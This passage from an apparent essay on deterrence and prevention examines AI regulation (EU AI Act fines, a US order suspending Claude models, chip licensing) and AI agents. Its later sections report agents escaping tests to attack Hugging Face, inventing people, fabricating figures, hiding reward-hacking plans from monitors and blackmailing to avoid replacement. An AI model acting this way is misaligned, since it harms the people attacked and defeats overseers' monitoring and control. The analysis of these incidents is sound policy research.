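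Companies have lawyers who know the penalties and can estimate the chance of detection. Severity might therefore influence them more than it influenced 18-year-olds in Florida, though the corporate studies can't confirm this. The lawyers can also work out when a violation is worth the fine. A company that knows it faces nothing worse than a fine is in much the same position as the Haifa parents. A regulator can avoid this by keeping a penalty that the company can't treat as a cost of business, such as revoking its licence, and by making clear when it would impose that penalty.

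Some findings about individuals hardly apply to companies. Companies don't age out of crime, as many people do by 40, and they can't be jailed, although their managers can. But Simpson and colleagues think that damage to a public company's reputation can be a powerful deterrent.

If a rule blocks an activity in one country, a company with a foreign subsidiary may move the activity to another, the same kind of displacement seen with British steering locks. The company can also afford engineers to get round a device and lobbyists to seek repeal of the requirement. But inspectors can check a few large sites for tampering far more easily than they can check millions of cars.

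The size of the possible harm matters too. A fall of 6 to 13 per cent in crime calls is a success for a city that receives thousands of them. If one violation by one company could kill thousands of people, reducing the chance by 13 per cent would leave most of the danger in place. We can't infer from studies of common offences how well a threat would prevent a disaster that has never happened.

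## Fines, stop orders and chip controls against AI developers

Legislators regulating AI developers have to choose between threats and prevention without good evidence about the disasters they fear most. So far they have relied mainly on fines. A few laws also let officials order a company to stop, and some researchers want to build controls into the chips that AI models run on.

### Fines and withdrawals under the EU AI Act

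The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Developers can release these models without approval. But they must document them, and the makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

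Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings, and give the developer a chance to answer them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

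The power to take a model off the market does not depend on intent or negligence. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that had taken every reasonable care could still have to withdraw its model, just as a carmaker may have to recall a car with a fault nobody could have foreseen.

This makes sense, because a fine is a way to blame the company, while a withdrawal protects the public. But the article requires officials to show oddly little about the danger. Before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a large-scale risk, an evaluation of the model must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal, though withdrawal is more drastic. A court would probably still want evidence, since a recall is hardly necessary if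 a smaller fix would be enough. Another article gives developers a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this in an emergency.

*Article 92* allows the European Commission to gather its own evidence by demanding access to a model, including its source code, and appointing independent experts to test it.

A withdrawal request is a stop order. If a developer ignores it, the Commission's remedy is another fine under Article 101, with the same ceiling. The Commission must again show intent or negligence, which should be easy if the developer read the request and carried on. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If another year of sales would earn more than that, the developer might treat the fine as a price, as the Haifa parents seem to have done. Article 101 mentions periodic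 penalty payments, which could make continued defiance more expensive, but it sets no daily rate.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and began by requesting information from developers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests by 26 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some had to explain how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor what customers do. Others had failed to publish summaries of the material used to train their models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes supervision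 before August as very cooperative.

Two incidents that summer involving AI agents gave the Commission something more serious to investigate. Agents are systems that pursue a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a browser. During testing, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information", so neither company had yet received a fine or a withdrawal request over the incidents.

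It isn't clear whether the EU's AI Act covers the lab incidents, according to Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could penalize an escape but would have little power to prevent one.

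The threat also depends on how closely regulators watch developers. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Research on deterrence supports this advice, since it suggests that a high chance of detection deters more effectively than a heavy penalty.

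Political pressure may weaken the threat further. Soares reports that when the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. A developer that expects its government to retaliate has less reason to believe that the Commission will impose a large fine.

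### The American order against Fable and Mythos

The United States has no general law on advanced AI models like the EU's, but in June 2026 it stopped two of them within hours. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it switched off both models for all customers to comply, and that the letter contained no details of the government's security concern.

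According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government's reason for the control was that Amazon, one of its partners, had reported a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and the jailbreak would give its users Mythos's unusual ability to exploit weaknesses in software.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that people who defend computer systems use this ability every day. It also said it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI safety body and others.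 It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Suspending a model prevents only the harm that people couldn't already do with other models, even if officials are right to worry about it. If GPT-5.5 could do everything the jailbreak allowed, the order made nobody safer and interrupted the work of many lawful users. But if the jailbreak gave the public the full abilities of Mythos, the danger was new. The government never published the evidence that would settle this, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak.

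On 26 June the government let selected American organizations use Mythos again, and four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. So the order worked both as a stop order on one company and as a licensing requirement that the government used to obtain promises.

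American export controls normally rest on a 2018 statute that threatens wilful violators with up to 20 years in prison. The same statute exempts most export decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies. The government could therefore take two products away from all their users with less justification in court than the European Commission would need to defend a €15 million fine. Emerson's complaints about censors fit this episode well, because the officials acted quickly, kept their reasons private and left the company to argue afterwards.

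They also had some discretion over who could use the models. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he objected to "the government picking the customers". His distinction is a good one, because a rule that every model must pass a published test leaves officials less room for favouritism than a list of approved customers.

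The government could argue that software can spread in hours and a hearing takes weeks. That justifies a short emergency order, but doesn't explain why the government couldn't give the company its reasons, or put its evidence before a judge, within the following 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

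### State laws and bills in Congress

The main American state laws rely on the threat of punishment. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety plan and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a release. The state doesn't generally have to prove intent or negligence, although the law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

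New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of very serious harm. The governor and legislators removed that ban when they agreed on the final text, leaving duties to plan and report. A penalty for failing to report an incident may help prevent later ones, but it doesn't forbid the release that led to the incident.

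In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter system. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, nobody could release an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme, and a violator would pay at least $1 million a day. This comes close to a licence, except that the developer would not have to pass the tests. The minimum penalty would be small for a large company. One with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the penalty would cost it less than 2 per cent of its revenue.

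After the attack on Hugging Face, American legislators also proposed requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that can suspend or shut down a model when it poses a severe risk. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. The switch is a barrier that the developer controls, and it becomes part of a stop order if an official can require the developer to use it. It can't stop copies that strangers have downloaded to their own computers.

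| Measure | Kind | What officials must show | What happens to a company that disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine (Article 101) | Threat | An intentional or negligent breach | It pays up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU withdrawal (Article 93) | Stop order | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | It risks the same fine |
| California SB 53 | Threat | A breach of the duties to plan, publish or report | It pays up to $1 million per violation |
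| New York RAISE Act | Threat | A breach of similar duties | It pays up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Close to a licence | A release without taking part in federal tests | It would pay at least $1 million a day |
| US export controls | Licence or stop order | A national security concern, with little review by courts | It risks fines, and its managers risk prison |

None of these measures makes a release impossible, so all of them depend on the company having something to lose.

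### Requiring developers to insure themselves

A legislature could deal with inability to pay by requiring developers to insure against the harm they might cause. The United States already does this for nuclear power. Each reactor operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute to a further pool of more than $16 billion.

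An insurer with its own money at stake might inspect a developer's safeguards better than a government office with a few dozen staff. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there is no record of AI disasters. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests they didn't think they could price the risk.

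Compulsory insurance would then work as a licence issued by insurance companies. If none of them would cover a model, its developer couldn't release it, even though nobody had held a hearing or found the model dangerous. Small developers would suffer most. The state could reduce this problem by selling cover itself, but it would then have to estimate the risk, and taxpayers would bear the losses. Cover also has a limit, so developers could still be unable to pay for the largest disasters.

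### Chips that need a licence to run

A stop order works only if the company obeys it, but chips could be designed to enforce the order by shutting down. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialized chips, and a handful of companies design nearly all of them, so a government would have few firms to regulate.

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a method called offline licensing. It would work roughly like this:

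1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, a protected counter and a public key, a number that lets the chip check a digital signature but not create one.
2. A licensing office keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to sign a message allowing one particular chip to do a fixed amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds that amount to its counter. It doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can deliver the message on a memory stick.
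4. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new licence, and it rejects any licence it has already used.

The office could stop a developer by not renewing the licences. The delay would depend on how much work each licence allowed. A chip with a 30-day allowance could keep running for up to 30 days, which is too slow for an emergency. A one-day allowance would stop it sooner, but a fault at the office could then halt every chip in the country by the next day.

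A milder design would slow the chip when its licence lapsed. If a developer lost its licences and each chip fell to a tenth of its normal speed, a three-month training run would take 30 months. The developer could still answer some of its customers' questions, and a hospital that depended on the model wouldn't lose it completely.

Owners would have a strong reason to break either design, so some researchers propose chips that disable themselves after tampering. Sensors or a fine mesh of wires around the chip would detect an attempt to open it, and the chip would then erase the secret keys it needs to operate. This resembles Quinn's automatic device, because a penalty follows a forbidden act without any official deciding to impose it. But an accident, such as a technician dropping the chip, could also trigger the penalty, and the owner would lose a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.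 A design that let the manufacturer inspect and restore the chip would be fairer, but it would also give attackers another way in.

Parts of this technology already exist. Many chips check that their software carries the manufacturer's signature, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. Banks protect their secret keys with devices that can erase the keys if someone opens the device. But no government requires AI chips to have a renewable licence, and the complete system remains a proposal. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require a more modest feature that helps verify the location of exported chips.

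In 2021 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold a graphics card designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit. A government licence would need much better protection, enough to withstand foreign intelligence services as well as hobbyists.

### Who would hold the key

Whoever held the private key could switch off the chips used by a company, a university or another country's hospitals. A government might use that power against its critics, and a thief who copied the key could issue licences to anyone. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in 2025 that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The security problem is real, though Nvidia also has a commercial reason to raise it, since foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can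 turn off.

Designers can divide the power to issue licences. A chip might accept a licence only if three of five independent offices had signed it, so that no single official or thief could issue one. But this would also make it easier to refuse a licence, because any three offices could block a company by doing nothing. A better arrangement would renew licences automatically unless a court ordered otherwise. This would follow the Supreme Court's rule for film censors in *Freedman*, which requires the official who wants a ban to go to a judge.

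It is also hard to tell from a chip's operations what it is being used for. Training a dangerous model and training one that forecasts the weather both consist largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers. A licence that limits total computation would stop large projects of either kind. To distinguish them, the office would have to inspect the code or the data, which would expose trade secrets and private information.

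Chip controls would also take years to become useful. Engineers have to design and test the security features, manufacturers have to build them into a new generation of chips, and developers keep their old ones. Suppose companies already own ten million unrestricted chips and buy two million controlled ones a year. If every old chip kept working, controlled chips would take five years to make up half the total. Newer chips are faster, so they would provide half the computing power sooner. In the meantime, though, better methods could let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

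A rule covering every AI chip would be an impossibility structure in Rich's sense, so it needs a stronger justification than a stop order against one company. But the hardware takes time to put in place, so a government that waited for a proven danger before requiring it would probably be too late. The government could require the hardware early and also require a court order before anyone could refuse a licence. That would reduce the burden on developers, but a later government could change the court-order requirement after the chips were in place.

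### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

No national licensing office can control another country's developers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain overwhelming power through AI. A state might start with spying and covert interference in training, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. The three writers call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of powerful states.

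Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. In Kavka's example, retaliation can't save anyone, because the enemy's missiles have already landed. Sabotage would come before the rival had finished its system, so if the threat failed, carrying it out could still prevent the harm. Because the threatened act is itself outright prevention, it avoids the main objection to punishment, that it comes too late. A state that threatened sabotage would also not need to intend something pointless.

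A state that threatens to bomb a rival's data centre might still intend something wrong, because the attack could kill the people who work there and start a war. The rival might only have been building a better medical model, and an outsider would find it hard to tell. The state would have to attack after it had good evidence of the danger but before the project succeeded, and there may be no such moment. If a training run is spread over many sites, or if the advance comes from a better method rather than more chips, spies may notice too late.

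The threat could also encourage the attack it is meant to avoid. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its projects or build them underground, and seeing this could lead its rival to strike early. To reduce these dangers, states would be asked under the proposal to explain in advance what they would attack, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection. Inspection seems the most valuable of these measures, because it would let a country show that a project was harmless. But if two rivals trusted each other enough to allow thorough inspections, they might also be able to agree on limits and keep sabotage as a backup.

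### An untested release

Suppose a developer plans to publish a powerful model on Friday for anyone to download. It hasn't tested whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and a proper test would take six weeks. Once strangers have copied the model, nobody can recall it. The developer believes the model is safe. The state can allow the release and threaten to punish the developer if something goes wrong, or it can order the developer to test the model first.

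People who think threats need the stronger justification would favour the order. Six weeks of delay is a small harm, while punishing the managers after an epidemic would hurt them without bringing back the dead. On Elzein's argument, the state would also share the blame for the conflict on Friday if it could have set up a public laboratory to test models quickly and never did. It should build the laboratory, but it may still ask the developer to wait.

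Someone who thinks prevention needs the stronger justification would ask what the state knows about the model. "Untested" means that nobody has shown it to be either safe or dangerous. The state needs specific evidence of danger if a model is more like a newspaper article, but the missing test is enough if it is more like a medicine. Part of a model's value is the information it provides, but testing whether it helps with viruses needn't involve judging its political opinions, so the medical comparison seems better for this test. Those who think prevention needs the stronger justification would still want a judge, a short deadline and published reasons, all of which were missing from the order against Fable and Mythos.

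The right of self-protection supports the order if releasing the model would expose others to a serious risk without their consent. The developer's good faith matters less to the order, since a person may sometimes defend herself against an innocent threat. But good faith makes later punishment harder to justify, because Farrell's principle applies only to people who knowingly do wrong. The state could make punishment easier to justify by announcing beforehand that releasing such a model without the test is a crime. Then the developer would know it was doing wrong, whatever it believed about the model. Alexander would require only that warning and a wrongful act, while Farrell would also limit the penalty.

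Suppose the delay costs $60 million, the harm would be $500 billion, and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. The test is then worth the delay if the model has more than about a 1 in 6,700 chance of causing that harm. If the test also blocks 2 per cent of safe models, each worth $3 billion, the expected cost rises by about $60 million, and the chance of harm has to exceed about 1 in 3,300. Nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened. If the developer estimates it at 1 in 100,000 and the regulator at 1 in 100, they will reach opposite conclusions about whether the test is worth the cost.

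This uncertainty gives developers their best argument. Like drug regulators, officials who fear blame for a disaster have a reason to exaggerate small risks. A model kept off the market might have helped doctors, or programmers who protect hospitals from cyberattacks, and those people will never know what they missed. Repeated delays could also let a less careful company in another country take the lead. But developers profit from early release and bear only part of the harm, which gives them a reason to understate small risks, so neither side's estimate deserves much trust without an outside test.

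A six-week delay for such a test leaves most of the benefits intact, unlike an indefinite ban, and the developers' objections apply much more strongly to a ban. They also apply more strongly to a model that customers use only through the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it if a problem appears. For such a model, a threat of punishment combined with close monitoring may be enough. A review before release would not have prevented the attacks on Hugging Face and other organizations, which happened while the companies were still testing. Preventing those attacks would have required better barriers around the tests.

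## Limits on deployed AI systems and their users

A user may ask a deployed model to help with a crime, and a model working as an agent may do something forbidden that nobody asked for. A threat of punishment can influence the user, who has money and freedom to lose. It is much less clear what an AI agent has to lose, or whether the prospect of losing it would change what the agent does.

### Refusing, banning and prosecuting users

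Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him break into a company's computers. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, and may also run a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If he keeps asking, the developer can close his account, and if he attacks the computers, the state can prosecute him.

The model's refusal is a barrier, while the user's ban and prosecution carry out threats. The barrier is modest because it denies the user only this model's help. A locksmith who won't teach lock-picking leaves a burglar free to learn it elsewhere. How much a refusal prevents therefore depends on how good the other sources of help are.

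Prosecution is a weak threat against many hackers, who may live abroad or be hard to identify. Under Becker's condition, deterring someone who expects to make $50,000 from an attack and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of conviction takes a penalty as bad as losing $50 million. A ban is more likely than a conviction, but it is a small penalty for a hacker who can open another account.

One advantage of a ban over a refusal is that it can be based on a record of what a person has done. A company that reviews a month of requests may see a pattern that no single request reveals, and it can ban that user without restricting anyone else. Bans are a reasonable way to deal with fraud or spam, where one answer does limited damage, but they come too late if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster.

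### Who gets the full abilities of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access later.

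OpenAI defined the danger levels, decided which one Astra had reached and chose the testers. Altman had objected when officials picked the customers for an earlier model, but outsiders had no more say when his own company picked them for Astra.

There is good reason to check the person as well as the request, because security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, and their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. The owner's permission makes their work lawful, but the model usually can't verify it. A bank's security team can prove who it is fairly easily, but a volunteer who maintains free software or a student looking for flaws may find it harder, and many useful discoveries come from such people.

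Anthropic has measured how often a similar barrier blocks ordinary requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers made 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous answers from a model, mainly about chemical and other weapons. Classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version described in 2026 refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would still block 50,000. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the error rate is lower than the refusal rate. Errors are probably more common in cybersecurity, because lawful and criminal requests overlap much more there.

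OpenAI and Anthropic both let people appeal when they lose an account. A refused request usually has no comparable appeal, though the user can reword it, try another company's model or apply for wider access. This seems tolerable for one request, since hearing an appeal would be a greater burden than the mistake, but it is much less tolerable for someone whose work the system blocks every day. Companies could give reasons when they turn down an application for wider access, and have a person reconsider the decision within a few days. There are few enough applications to make that practical, unlike refusals.

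### When the barrier belongs to a company

The rule against prior restraints and Rich's worries about impossibility structures both concern the government, so neither applies to a company that decides for itself what its model will refuse. Emerson's practical complaints still apply to the company's classifier, as they do to a government filter. Unlike a censor, a company has an incentive to avoid refusing too much, because customers may leave. But one disaster could cost it more than thousands of annoyed customers would, so it may still refuse too much.

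The better defence of the company is that a user can go elsewhere. When the English state licensed every printer, a writer without approval could not lawfully publish, but a writer turned down by a single printer could try another. Users of AI models can do the same as long as several companies offer similar ones. If only three companies had models that could find a certain kind of security flaw, and all three refused to help, a hospital's security staff would be nearly as badly off as under a legal ban.

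The defence also weakens if the government is behind the refusal. After a company makes promises like those Anthropic made to get the export controls lifted, users may be unable to tell whether the company or the government decided on a refusal. A company needs less justification than a state for withholding its help, but it needs more as its customers lose alternatives. Officials who ask for a refusal should have to defend it as their own act.

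### Sanctions as costs for an AI agent

In *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024), the legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor make a detailed case for trying to deter AI agents themselves. They discuss acts by an agent that would be crimes if a human did them, and for which no human is criminally responsible. In their example, a company tells a trading agent to maximize profit, and the agent learns to manipulate the market, which its designers neither intended nor foresaw. The agent can pursue a plan, but Nerantzi and Sartor think blaming it would be a mistake because it can't respond to moral reasons.

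They propose to make crime unprofitable for it instead. They imagine an agent that gives every outcome a score and picks the action with the highest expected score. Manipulation earns 10 if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because the company's reputation suffers. Honest trading earns 2. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, manipulation is worth

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6,

so the agent manipulates the market. Now add a sanction of 100 for detected manipulation. Its expected value falls by 20, to −10.4, and the agent trades honestly.

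Nerantzi and Sartor argue that this theory of deterrence suits machines better than people. An agent of this kind calculates by design and, in their view, has no moral rights, whereas people often miscalculate and have rights that forbid the state to use them merely as examples. Hegel objected that threatening people with punishment treats them like dogs, but that objection has no force if there is no one to insult.

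But no court can fine the trading agent, because it owns nothing. The sanction affects it only because a designer has written the sanction into its scoring. A designer who can do that might be able to write in an outright prohibition instead. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that such a law-abiding machine is possible, but answer that it would need separate mechanisms for profit and law, while their design needs only one. They also point out that private law sometimes lets people break a contract and pay compensation, which a machine that treated every rule as absolute could not do. They also suggest a mixed design that forbids the gravest crimes and heavily penalizes lesser ones in the scoring.

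These are good reasons to let an agent weigh the sanction for breaking a contract against the gain. They are weaker reasons to let it do the same with market manipulation, which Nerantzi and Sartor want to eliminate. In their example, any sanction above 38 would deter the agent. If the chance of detection fell to 2 per cent, the sanction would have to exceed 398, and the original sanction of 100 would no longer be enough.

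Nerantzi and Sartor's model also assumes that the agent can predict the chance of detection but can't change it. An agent that could hide its actions would have a reason to, since hiding them would make crime profitable again. Most agents that companies now build from language models have no explicit score to which a designer could add a sanction. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that machines of the kind they describe were still rare.

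The threat of punishment may therefore do more good when it applies to people. *AI Crime*, a Max Planck Institute research project on the same problem, would punish only humans who fail to build a compliance mechanism into their agents or who delegate to them carelessly.

### Agents that read about fines

Reading that a penalty exists still sometimes changes what a language-model agent does. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the required certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what the agent read about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times.

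In some versions, the agent read that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine was no more than the money saved by breaking the rule, so breaking it would not have lost money even if an audit were certain. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier. In the firm wording, the regulation required certified suppliers, while in the neutral wording it was described only as covering the purchase.

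| Model | Firm wording, no fine | Firm wording, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

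Okamoto and colleagues compare this result with the Haifa day-care centres, where a small fine for collecting children late seemed to make parents see lateness as a service they could pay for instead of a breach of duty. They overstate the result when they write that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in every model. Under the firm wording, five of the twelve models stayed at 100 per cent compliance. With only 25 runs per combination, drops of a few points could also be due to chance, though the largest drops are too big for that.

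A stronger threat could restore compliance. Gemini's compliance returned to 100 per cent under the firm wording when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. News that another company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance under the small fine from 8 to 92 per cent. But the company, not the agents, would have paid these fines, and the researchers had told the agents to keep costs down, so the agents were responding to a threat against their employer, much as a careful accountant would.

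The threat's effect also depended on what else the agent read. When an employee added that the purchase was urgent, compliance under the neutral wording and small fine fell to 9 per cent or less in every model. The experiment concerned printer toner and mostly used models that anyone can download, so the exact percentages may not carry over to more advanced agents or more serious crimes.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about deterrence

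In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents that developers, governments, researchers or victims documented between February and September 2026. They call the AI agents involved deviant rather than criminal because they broke rules without the kind of intent that criminal law assumes.

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest incident. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Humans had set up the tests, but none directed it. Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In a smaller incident, an agent that couldn't find some earnings figures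 made up nine of them and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

Classical deterrence works on someone who anticipates a penalty, and Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that it has "no referent in the record". This doesn't show that threats fail against AI agents, because the incidents did not test an announced penalty, and an agent deterred by a threat would not have entered the record. Lemieux and Abouzeid stress that they could study only rule-breaking that somebody noticed and disclosed, so their cases can't show how common rule-breaking is or what causes it.

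Information about the rules sometimes changed what AI systems did, even without a threat. In follow-up tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack significantly less often when there were signs that the attack was unauthorized. One agent in the Hugging Face incident called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others joined in even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

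### Penalties in training and threats of replacement

The nearest thing to punishing an AI model is probably a penalty in training. The developer scores the model's attempts at a task, and an automatic process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied such penalties in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Their model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. It wrote out its reasoning first, often including its intention to cheat. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions.

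The researchers then lowered the model's score whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with more of it, the model kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped writing down its plans, so the monitor missed much of the cheating.

Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to enforcement by changing how they offend. For example, a drug dealer may learn to spot undercover officers and keep dealing. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that nobody has shown the two to have the same cause. Even if the causes differ, a developer that penalizes what its monitor reads may find that the monitor no longer detects misconduct. It would do better to penalize bad conduct that it can verify by other means, and keep the written reasoning out of the scoring.

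Threatening to replace a model can also lead it to blackmail someone. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him in more than 3 per cent of runs.

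The executive planned to replace the model whatever it did, so the replacement was not a punishment. A threat that applied only to misconduct would at least let the model avoid the penalty by behaving well. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent trying to avoid a loss may act against the person who can impose it. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few options besides blackmail, so the percentages don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

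### Changing the agent's surroundings

Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend situational prevention, which means changing the setting in which people offend rather than the people themselves. Its advantage here is that it doesn't require knowing what, if anything, motivates an agent. From criminology they take the idea that three parties can prevent an offence. A handler keeps a would-be offender in check, a guardian watches over whatever he might attack, and a place manager runs the location where it could happen.

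All three safeguards failed in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI, the handler, had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, though it reports that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The test environment, which OpenAI also managed, didn't contain the agents. Hugging Face's own security system detected the attack but didn't alert the on-call staff.

Their remedies include checking that a test environment is closed, telling the agent which systems are off limits, letting staff stop a test quickly, and giving the agent an acceptable way to give up. In the test that preceded the Hugging Face attack, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the agents' discussion concerned those 198. If a developer rewards only solutions, an agent with an impossible task cannot get a reward honestly. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping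 safely.

Of these measures, only the closed environment prevents conduct outright. The others resemble the gentler alternatives that Elzein accuses states of neglecting. Her argument from necessity applies well here because developers keep running such tests and have a special responsibility for what they build. Many of the remedies also burden nobody outside the company.

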